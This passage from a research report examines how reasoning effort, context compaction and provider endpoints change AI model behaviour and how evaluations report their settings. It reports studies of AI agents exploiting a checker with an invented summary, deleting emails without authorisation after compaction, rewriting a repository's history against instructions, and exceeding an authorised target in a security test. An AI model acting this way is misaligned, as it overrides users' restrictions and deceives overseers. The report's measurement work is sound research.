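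Random tokens are also an extreme kind of filler. GPT-4.1 nano did better on harmful tasks when the filler was ordinary prose, and both models maintained their performance at longer context lengths when the filler came before the task rather than after it. The study is good evidence that refusal rates from short prompts may not apply to long ones, but weak evidence of how refusals change in a normal long conversation. Hadeliya and colleagues accessed every model except GPT-4.1 nano through OpenRouter, so a provider's own safety filter could have affected some results.

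### Small and uncertain effects

Reasoning effort sometimes makes little difference. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 61.5% of cases at low effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra-high.

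The rates rise with effort, but only by 4.3 points in total, and each has a margin of error of about 7 points. The study's main results also include a run of GPT-5.4 mini with the same prompt and extra-high effort, which scored 60.5%, lower than all four rates. Two runs of what appears to be the same setup therefore differed by more than the lowest and highest effort levels did. More effort may still help slightly, but the instructions mattered far more. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in only 36.5% of cases when the prompt told it to edit the code, but in 88.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and change nothing if the bug was gone.

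Reasoning effort may have had a larger effect in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), but the evidence is weak. In the main experiment, eight models played a company's financial assistant and read documents with ambiguous warning signs. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator was not worried. An instruction to maximise profit made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. For o4-mini, the most susceptible model, the increase was 20.7 points.

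In a small follow-up, the instruction increased o4-mini's dismissals by about 20 points at low and default effort but by only 3 points at high effort. The follow-up had ten trials per combination of settings, and So calls the result preliminary. Even if each figure combines all three of the study's documents, it would rest on only about 30 trials with the instruction and 30 without. The 17-point drop would then be about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The study gives no separate figure for Grok 3 Mini, the other susceptible model in the follow-up. The three models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every effort level.

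### Why the direction differs

More reasoning lets a model infer more from the text it is given. In the scattered requests, it may work out that the pieces together describe something harmful, and a model trained to refuse such requests may then refuse. In the task with the empty file, it may work out that the checking program will accept an invented summary. A model that reasons very little may miss both facts.

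Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also distinguish between exploits that a model commits almost by reflex and those it plans. More reasoning gives a model the chance to reconsider a reflex, but it also helps with planning. This could explain why Claude's exploits were at least as common without reasoning as at any effort level, yet became more common between low and high effort. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

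The effect on refusals also depends on the model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a model's internal activations to estimate how close it was to refusing as it reasoned about a harmful request. In models with poor safety scores, this refusal signal dropped sharply at the end of the reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and led to more refusals. In models with better safety training, such as the reasoning version of Qwen3, the signal hardly dropped and sometimes rose. Longer reasoning could therefore make one model less likely to refuse and another more likely.

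Results on other kinds of behaviour are just as mixed. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight models on 576 requests for help with shifting power from one party to another. The odds of refusal were 0.31 times the odds without reasoning at the first of two reasoning levels, and 0.21 times at the second. A model that refuses a request half the time without reasoning would therefore refuse it about 24% of the time at the first level and 17% at the second. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.54 for the second level, but the direction is clearly the opposite of what Fu and colleagues found. Fewer refusals aren't necessarily worse behaviour, since refusing an acceptable request is also a mistake.

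In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. Deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones, and were more likely to change when the researchers reworded the question, sampled again or added noise to the activations. On their account, reasoning tends to move a model from a deceptive answer toward a more stable, honest one. The text of the reasoning was often a poor guide to the final answer, so an evaluator can't count on reading a few samples of it to predict whether more reasoning will help.

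Effort can also change what a model focuses on. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared six models at default and high effort. Five scored better overall at high effort, but the models also gave in under pressure more often. A model gave in only at high effort in 66 pairs of runs, and only at default effort in 37.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the exception. On 28 tasks that required it to notice a problem nobody was responsible for, its success rate fell from 52% at default effort to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more tokens at high effort but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where it would have found the problem.

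Extra effort can also lead a model to do too much. In a task from Sun and colleagues to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort checked its work more thoroughly but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a saved version it was supposed to keep. The model passed the same task at a lower effort level.

The highest effort level is therefore not reliably the safest or the most dangerous, yet some benchmarks, including the Endpoint Accuracy Index, test models only at that level. Evaluators have to test a model at medium effort to know how it behaves there.

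### What "low" and "high" mean

It is tempting to compare two models by setting both to "high", but the word does not stand for a fixed amount of reasoning. Developers create the levels in very different ways, as Sun and colleagues describe:

| Model | How the developer creates effort levels |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Trains the model to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt |
| Qwen3 | Interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a token budget |
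| DeepSeek V4 | Combines specialist models trained with different length penalties and context windows |
| Kimi K3 | Penalises the model in training for going over a token budget set for each problem |
| Inkling | Trains the model with a numerical effort value and a cost for every token |

The range of levels also differs between models. GLM-5.2's lowest reasoning level is called "high", so an evaluator who sets every model to high would run GLM-5.2 at its minimum and some other models near their maximum.

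The meanings of "low" and "high" effort also vary when researchers set token limits themselves. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set the limit for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2,480 reasoning tokens for low effort and 16,000 for high effort. In Fu and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b used an average of 599 reasoning tokens at high effort. The low-effort limit in the first study was about four times the high-effort average in the second, although a limit and an average are not directly comparable and the tasks were different.

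Switching reasoning off doesn't always reduce total computation. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort. These tasks cost more than four times as much with reasoning off, because the agent took many more steps and each one reprocessed the growing conversation.

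Models don't always solve more tasks at higher effort either. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a command-line environment, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Sun and colleagues avoid reading much into such reversals because they ran each task only once per level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

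Evaluators can make reasoning effort levels easier to interpret by recording how many reasoning tokens a model used. This would also help reveal when a setting never reached the model, as happened with gpt-oss-120b between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock.

### What a full context window removes

Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning because of a bug, but agents often lose information by design. A long task eventually fills the context window, and the software has to make room. The simplest method, truncation, keeps the most recent messages and drops the rest. Many agents instead use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier conversation. Either method can remove an instruction that the user gave at the start, leaving the agent to continue the task without it.

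In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user told it to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted some afterwards in 30 of them.

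The before-and-after comparison is not entirely fair, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction and might have taken it as permission even with the full conversation in view. Comparing the summaries gives better evidence. The user's restriction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those sessions (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted the restriction (37%).

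Even when the user repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between two failures: compaction can delete an instruction, or the model can pay too little attention to an instruction that remains in a long context. A better summary would fix only the first problem.

In larger tests, Wang and colleagues placed restrictions and preferences like this one in long conversations. The methods they tested kept 17% of these on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the instructions users gave at the start. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the best summaries, but its results ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the kind of conversation and the summarising prompt.

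The size of an endpoint's context window affects when an agent compacts its history. If compaction starts at 80% of the window, a 300,000-token session will trigger it after about 102,000 tokens on an endpoint with a 128,000-token window, but never on one with a one-million-token window. If compaction drops a user's restriction, the same weights could respect it through one provider and ignore it through another. A larger window does not guarantee better behaviour, though, because the model then has to follow the instruction across a much longer text.

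Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) made models with one-million-token windows compact after only 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and their scores barely changed. In a programming task, an agent can recover most of what it needs by reopening the files, but not a user's instruction that existed only in the conversation. In real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

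Wang and colleagues tried storing such instructions separately and adding them back after each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions without changing the model, and the models then followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Most of these questions offered a choice between two answers, which is easier than following a restriction in the middle of a long task. The method also depends on recognising which of a user's remarks are lasting instructions, which users do not always make clear.

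## Testing whether an endpoint matches the original model

A customer can see an endpoint's model name and output, but not its weights or settings. The customer can check whether the endpoint matches the named model by sending the same prompts to it and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the answers. The Endpoint Accuracy Index does this with benchmark scores. But two endpoints can get the same score while producing different text, and many tasks have no correct answer to score. A more general method tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

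Suppose a tester asks for a choice of 1, 2 or 3 and sends this prompt 50 times to each side:

| Answer | Reference | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |

The endpoint returned 1 more often, but two batches from the same model would also differ somewhat. A permutation test estimates how much. The tester mixes all 100 answers, randomly splits them into two groups of 50, and repeats this thousands of times. In about 8% of these splits, the two groups would differ at least as much as the real ones. The usual threshold is 5%, so the counts are only weak evidence of a difference. With 200 requests per side and the same percentages, the groups would differ that much in fewer than one split in 10,000. With enough requests, even a tiny difference will cross the threshold.

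Ordinary text is harder to compare by counting how often each answer appears. Llama 3 can produce any of about 128,000 tokens at each step, so two 50-token answers are rarely identical, even from the same model.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, got around this by measuring partial similarity. Their method lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the provider returns only text. It does this for pairs of reference answers (*RR*), pairs of endpoint answers (*EE*) and mixed pairs (*RE*), and combines the average similarities:

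$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{EE} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RE}$$

If reference answers match each other at 20 positions on average, endpoint answers match each other at 22, and mixed pairs match at 15, then *D* is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If all the answers came from one distribution, the three averages would differ only by chance, and *D* would be close to zero. A permutation test shows whether *D* is larger than chance would explain.

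In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. It was much less likely to detect a model when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version. Eleven failed. At the study's 1% significance level, 31 faithful endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

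Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The output of its Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of Meta's weights as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. One possible reason is a lower temperature or a tighter top-p, either of which could make the output less varied without any change to the weights. In the published samples, Perplexity's endpoint continued a paragraph about a book with the same publisher and year all three times, while the output of the original weights varied more.

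A failed test does not necessarily mean worse answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores. Together AI passed every test, although it disclosed that it quantized models. The paper discloses that its co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

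### Fewer requests and repeated checks

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, scores these and the endpoint's answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens each token was, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the endpoint matches the copy, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of the endpoint's answers should fall in the lowest tenth. Finding 30 there would be strong evidence of a difference. The prompts are ordinary user questions, but the tester has to be able to run the model's weights.

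A tester can also compare an endpoint with its own past outputs, which requires no trusted copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint hourly costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

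Few providers return the probabilities this method needs. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) therefore uses only the output text. It searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the mix of answers.

### The same weights or the same behaviour

Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of each model as faithful, but honest providers differ in many more ways. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed only the system message on five small models. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of 15 cases, including three of the five in which the message was a single space, and the rank-based test reported one in 8 of 15. Such changes are common in practice. Wang and colleagues compared token counts for 75 OpenRouter endpoints with the official chat templates, and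 44% did not match.

One test looks at which tool a model picks, because models have stable preferences among equivalent tools. Each of its 20 requests offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendar services, and is repeated 50 times. The test flagged a difference in only one of the 15 cases with an added system message, yet it distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models.

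Wang and colleagues count the ten results from Model Equality Testing as false positives. This is correct if the test is meant to check whether the provider loaded the correct weights. An evaluator who wants to know whether results from a trusted copy also hold for the endpoint would disagree, because a hidden system message can change the answers as much as a different number format can.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds tolerance for such differences into a test for catching providers that secretly answer a share of requests with a cheaper model. The researchers ran the genuine model in 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which included various temperatures, repetition penalties and number formats and a default system prompt, and set the alarm threshold high enough to cover them all. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on 26 endpoints that appeared honest from the providers'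 descriptions and a short check. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting substitution in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of answers were substituted. The two older tests, adapted and recalibrated to tolerate the same range of configurations, detected none of the main substitutes at that share.

The tolerance had to be wide because, if the acceptable set had excluded penalty settings, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. That endpoint seems to apply such a penalty. But a test this tolerant misses many serving differences that matter to an evaluator. For example, endpoints with 4-bit weights passed on short answers.

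### Average and extreme deviation

Wu and colleagues released Ventor-QTest in August 2026 to test endpoints that change from one moment to the next. It reports one number for the usual deviation from a reference and another for rare, large deviations. It needs probabilities from the reference but not from the endpoint being tested.

For the first number, a tester sends 12 prompts 50 times each. Every prompt asks for a choice among two to four digits, sometimes with stated odds. Wu and colleagues compare the answers with the reference's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

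$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q(i)\,\ln\frac{Q(i)}{P(i)}$$

*P(i)* is the reference's probability for answer *i*, and *Q(i)* is the endpoint's. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly, and it grows as the endpoint gives more weight to answers that are unlikely under the reference. If the percentages in the earlier table were the true probabilities, it would be

$$0.72\ln\frac{0.72}{0.50} + 0.18\ln\frac{0.18}{0.30} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} \approx 0.10$$

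Even a perfect endpoint would score about 0.02 on average from 50 answers, because random counts never match the probabilities exactly. Wu and colleagues estimate this amount by simulation, subtract it, and average the results over the 12 prompts to get the "average fidelity loss". The 600 one-token requests cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's prices.

For the second number, the endpoint writes a text, and the reference model gives probabilities for each of 500 tokens. The surprise of a token with probability *p* is −ln *p*. Suppose the reference gives "Lisbon" 90% and "Porto" 10%. The surprise is 0.11 for Lisbon and 2.30 for Porto, so the expected surprise, which is the average weighted by these probabilities, is 0.33. An endpoint that writes Porto 10% of the time matches the expected surprise on average, while one that writes it 20% of the time exceeds it by an average of 0.22.

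Wu and colleagues average this excess over the whole text and take the absolute value. They repeat this with 20 texts and look at the largest values, which they call the "extreme fidelity loss". An endpoint that usually behaves normally but sometimes sends a request to a faulty server could have a low average across the texts but a few very high values. The measure can miss a difference when positive and negative deviations within one text cancel out.

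### Seven routes to DeepSeek V4 Flash

Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Six belonged to outside providers. The seventh was DeepSeek's own API, tested against itself as a control. The extreme deviation in the table is the 95th percentile of the 20 texts. The last two columns come from Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks per route:

| Route | Average deviation | Extreme deviation | Tasks passed | Runs with errors |
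|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 0.025 | 53.9% | 22 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.020 | 51.7% | 23 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.054 | 37.1% | 48 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.026 | 59.6% | 14 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.017 | 42.7% | 32 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.048 | 58.4% | 22 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.022 | 50.6% | 26 |

All six outside routes differed from the reference on the digit prompts by more than chance would explain, while the official control did not. The routes rank differently by extreme deviation, with only DigitalOcean and StreamLake standing out. Aliyun has by far the largest average deviation, but its extreme deviation is slightly below that of DeepSeek's own API.

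Neither measure had a detectable link to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The seven scores ranged from 69.7% to 74.7%, each with a standard error of about 3 points, so all the routes could be equally accurate. With so little variation, the study could hardly have found a link.

The differences were larger on Terminal-Bench. Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many model requests they usually took on five of the other routes. On DigitalOcean, the route with the largest extreme deviation, the model passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of tasks and 13.6% of the longest quarter. On those five routes, the pass rate fell from 76.5% to 28.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a long task gives an extreme deviation more chances to ruin the result, but they present this as exploratory.

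The data do not support a general link between extreme deviation and failure on long tasks. StreamLake had nearly as large an extreme deviation as DigitalOcean, yet it passed more tasks than DeepSeek's own API. Across the seven routes in the table, the correlation between extreme deviation and tasks passed is about −0.2. Without DigitalOcean it is about +0.7, so the negative correlation depends on a single provider.

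Slowness is also a simpler explanation for DigitalOcean's failures, since the agent ran out of time in 47 of its 56 failed tasks. A slow endpoint will fail long tasks even if its output matches the original model's. The gap between DigitalOcean and the other routes was largest in the second-shortest quarter of tasks, at 31 points, and narrowed to 15 in the longest. Wu and colleagues ran the deviation tests and the benchmark at different times, so they cannot tell whether the endpoint was deviating when the tasks failed.

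The results are better evidence that an average can hide differences between endpoints than that extreme deviations cause failures. Testing the second claim properly would require many more routes, deviation checks during the benchmark, and a time limit long enough to separate slow answers from wrong ones.

### Token Arena's fidelity score

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, published in May, turned a similar comparison into a score out of 100. They compare token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature zero:

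$$F = 100\left(1-\frac{KL_{sym}}{Z}\right)$$

*KL<sub>sym</sub>* is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Z* is a scaling constant. An endpoint with a score of at least 99.5 counts as "faithful", one from 95 up to 99.5 as "drifted", and one below 95 as "quantized or modified". The reference is the developer's own API or, if there isn't one, the full-precision endpoint that appears most faithful.

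For gpt-oss-120b, *Token Arena* used Cerebras as the reference for 19 endpoints. The 13 that ran in BF16 averaged 99.7. The other six, sold under labels such as "FP8", "Turbo" or "Fast", averaged 92.1 and did nine points worse on the 2025 AIME. The score separated the two groups cleanly, which shows that it can detect quantization. But the labels had already disclosed that the six were different versions, so the results don't show that the score has uncovered any quantization a provider was hiding.

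The accuracy figures should also be read with caution. The best endpoint got 51.0% on the AIME, while Artificial Analysis had measured 93.3% for the same model and exam at high reasoning effort. *Token Arena* probably used lower reasoning effort or a shorter output limit, and either could change how much the endpoints' scores differ. A nine-point loss from 8-bit numbers is surprising because OpenAI released the model mostly in a 4-bit format. Cerebras is also a doubtful standard because it scored low in the Endpoint Accuracy Index, although its output limit may explain that.

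*Token Arena* publishes the divergence of every endpoint but penalises a provider only if it fails to disclose the change. This rule is reasonable for judging honesty, since a customer who picks a cheaper "Turbo" version has been told that it is different. It is less useful for judging behaviour, because a label gives the number format but not its effect on the answers or, as in Kadadekar's tests, on refusals, so an evaluator has to test a disclosed change as carefully as a hidden one.

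### What a match or a mismatch leaves open

A reliable difference between an endpoint and the original model does not show what caused it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) lists a different model, a search tool, other tools and changes to the serving stack as possible causes that its comparison of answers cannot tell apart. Asking the provider may not help. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

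A difference between an endpoint's output and the original model's does not show intent, since deliberate cost-cutting and an honest mistake can produce the same text. Audits of resellers, including *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) and *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), also look for other models sold under a false name, which is substitution rather than a serving difference.

The reference can itself behave differently from the plain weights. For example, the official Kimi K2 API uses its Enforcer to restrict tool calls. A closed model that only its developer serves has no independent copy to compare with.

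A match applies only to the kinds of requests tested. Ventor-QTest's first measure uses one-token answers, and most of Model Equality Testing's prompts asked for 50 tokens. An endpoint could pass both and still cut off long answers, lose the start of a long document or mangle tool calls. Moonshot's verifiers and the Endpoint Accuracy Index test some of these functions directly. AgentProv uses tool calls, but it tests which tool a model chooses, not whether the model can finish a task with that tool. A provider that recognised test queries could also treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

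Matching answers about digits or encyclopedia articles are also weak evidence of how an endpoint responds to harmful requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* applied Model Equality Testing to harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and to mathematics and science questions. It warns that passing the test does not certify that an endpoint serves the model faithfully, because the test compares only the samples collected.

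## Do evaluations fix and report these settings?

An endpoint check compares two sets of answers directly, but most published evaluations give only a score, so readers depend on the evaluator to explain how the model ran. The evaluator may have let settings vary between models, left the settings out of the report, or tested under settings that few users have. An evaluation can have any one of these problems without the others. For example, a benchmark that runs every model at temperature zero holds the temperature constant, but nobody can repeat the run if the report omits it. If the product samples at temperature 1, the score may also be a poor guide to the answers customers get.

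### Defaults in evaluation software

Evaluators rarely choose every setting themselves, because the program that runs the benchmark comes with defaults. Epoch AI compared four popular programs on GPQA Diamond. This is one of the easiest benchmarks to set up, since it consists of fixed questions with four fixed answers each, yet no two programs run it the same way:

| Program | Default temperature | System message | Asks for step-by-step reasoning |
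|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 (models reached through an API) | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | "You are a helpful assistant." | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | 1.0 | None | No |

"Default settings" therefore means little unless the evaluator names the program, and even OpenAI's two programs differ.

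A single program may also treat models differently. In simple-evals, older GPT models get a one-line system message, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets a long one, and reasoning models get none. This may be fairer than giving every model the same message, but the scores then reflect the messages as well as the models.

Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss-120b suggest that these differences matter little for current reasoning models on GPQA Diamond. Tests of agents are much more sensitive. An agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions, and sets the prompts and sampling. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Because a new scaffold changes several settings at once, these comparisons can't show which setting caused the difference.

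Some benchmarks also use a second model, which has its own settings. In tau-bench it plays the customer, and in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, it grades the answers. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. When Epoch AI tested providers on tau-bench, GLM-4.6 played both the agent and the customer, and each provider served the model for both roles. A faulty endpoint could therefore lower the score by making the agent worse or the customer harder to help.

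Even the set of questions may vary. OpenAI evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### What published results leave out

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often published results include the settings used to produce them. They built a public tool that combines results from leaderboards, evaluation programs and developers. On 4 June 2026, it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each had the fields needed to repeat the run.

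To count as complete, the record for most benchmarks needed only two fields, the temperature and the output limit. Benchmarks for agents also needed an evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits. At least one required field was missing for 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the output limit for 95.6%. At least 93.0% of combinations therefore lacked both, so evaluators who record one setting usually record the other. Every agent benchmark lacked its two extra fields and so counted as incomplete.

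This is a low standard for reproducibility. A result with a temperature and an output limit counts as complete even if the record omits the reasoning effort, provider, numerical precision, random seed and hardware. A score for gpt-oss-120b could count as complete even if the endpoint never received the effort setting. One record that Reuel and colleagues print, for GPT-4o on the HELM group of benchmarks, lists the platform that ran the model as "unknown".

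In other respects, the 96.5% figure may make reporting look worse than it is. A field counts as missing if it is absent from the database, and some evaluators may have given the setting in a footnote that was never entered there. Others had no choice of setting to report. The official API for Kimi K3, for example, accepts only one temperature. A large leaderboard that omits the temperature for all its models also adds many incomplete results through a single decision, and the benchmark MMLU-Pro alone supplies 5,079 results, about 5% of the database. The share of careless evaluators could therefore be well below 96.5%, but the problem isn't confined to one or two sources. Nineteen organisations reported 213 results for GPT-5, and 202 of those results lacked at least one of the two basic fields.

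Developers' records were less complete than those of outside evaluators. In 180 cases where both had reported the same model on the same benchmark, the outside records contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers' records contained 0.0%. With two fields per record, 16.6% would result if about 30 of the 180 outside records gave both and the rest gave neither. Developers know their own settings, so the gap probably reflects what they publish with a score, or what the database captured from it. The 180 cases are also less than half a percent of all model-benchmark pairs in the database.

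When organisations don't report their settings, it is hard to explain why their scores for the same model differ. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold used by Reuel and colleagues. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

Some of these disagreements have nothing to do with settings. Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while another evaluator, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different weights. The software that matches benchmark names was right in only 77.4% of a sample of 200, so some apparent disagreements could be between scores on different benchmarks. The threshold also ignores chance variation, which can exceed 5% on a small test.

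In this database, the developer is the only source for just 0.8% of results on public safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. However, developers run many of their most important safety tests internally and report the results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. Outsiders usually can't repeat those tests, so the developer's description of the settings matters even more.

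### The highest score and the usual behaviour

A test with well-documented settings can still be of little use to customers who use other settings. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers from November 2026, lists five effort levels for the company's newest public model: low, medium, high (the default on Anthropic's API), extra high and max. Anthropic recommends medium for chat and everyday work, and max for measuring the limits of the model's ability or for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter. An evaluator who follows this advice when testing those limits will use a setting that few customers need.

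In a test of dangerous capability, the highest score across all settings is the most informative one. Someone who wants a model's help writing malware can raise the effort setting, rewrite the prompt and try again, so a failure at medium effort offers little reassurance if the model succeeds at max. Even the highest score is only a lower limit on what the model can do, because a determined attacker may find a better setup than the evaluator did.

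The same reasoning fails for conduct, such as whether an agent deletes files without permission. Most users aren't searching for the setting that makes an agent misbehave, and many never change the default. If *m(c)* is the rate of unwanted actions in configuration *c*, and *w(c)* is that configuration's share of all use, then

$$\text{typical rate} = \sum_c w(c)\,m(c) \qquad\qquad \text{worst rate} = \max_c\, m(c)$$

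Neither has to equal the rate in the configuration with the highest capability score. In this invented example, an agent becomes both more capable and more careful as effort increases:

| Effort | Hard tasks solved | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 4% | 50% |
| Medium | 35% | 2% | 40% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 10% |

An evaluator who tests only at high effort will correctly conclude that the agent can solve half of the hard tasks, but will record deletions in only 1% of sessions. The deletion rate is 4% at low effort and averages 2.9% over all use. If higher effort made deletions more common, the same test would overstate the typical rate. The studies of exploits and of scattered harmful requests showed effects in both directions, so an evaluator can't test at the highest level and apply a standard correction.

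Anthropic's guide describes a milder change of this kind. On long tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes stops before finishing, perhaps with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, and it does this more often at low and medium effort. A test at max effort would therefore understate how often customers using lower settings see this problem.

The guide also advises customers to repeat their effort tests when they switch from Fable 5.1, because effort levels aren't equivalent across models. Safety evaluators have the same reason to repeat theirs. A default may also change after a test, as Claude Code's did in March 2026.

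### What developers disclose about their own tests

Anthropic sells the same weights as two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure the underlying capability and Fable to match what ordinary users get, and each section of the card names the model tested.

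This clearly separates a capability limit from typical use, but the names don't fully identify the configuration. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" when introducing the product, but "no safeguards" when explaining the tests. The tested version may therefore be less restricted than the one vetted customers receive.

The system prompt also affected the results. In Anthropic's standard tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. A company that builds its own application on the same weights without those instructions may not get the same improvement.

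Comparisons between different developers' models are even less reliable. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it runs some of the tests itself. If a source omits the effort level or the output limit, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between two models comes from their settings.

A single phrase about the configuration can change what a safety result means. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. Customers who used GPT-5.6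 Sol with safeguards on might have seen a very different rate. OpenAI states this condition only for GPT-5.6 Sol. It probably tested both models in the same way, but if Astra had its safeguards on, the comparison would reflect the safeguards as well as the model.

Developers can also misreport their own settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally reported that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. Anyone following the original card to reproduce the best result would have used the wrong setting. The highest effort level also did not give the highest score, so an evaluator looking for a model's limit may need to try more than one level.

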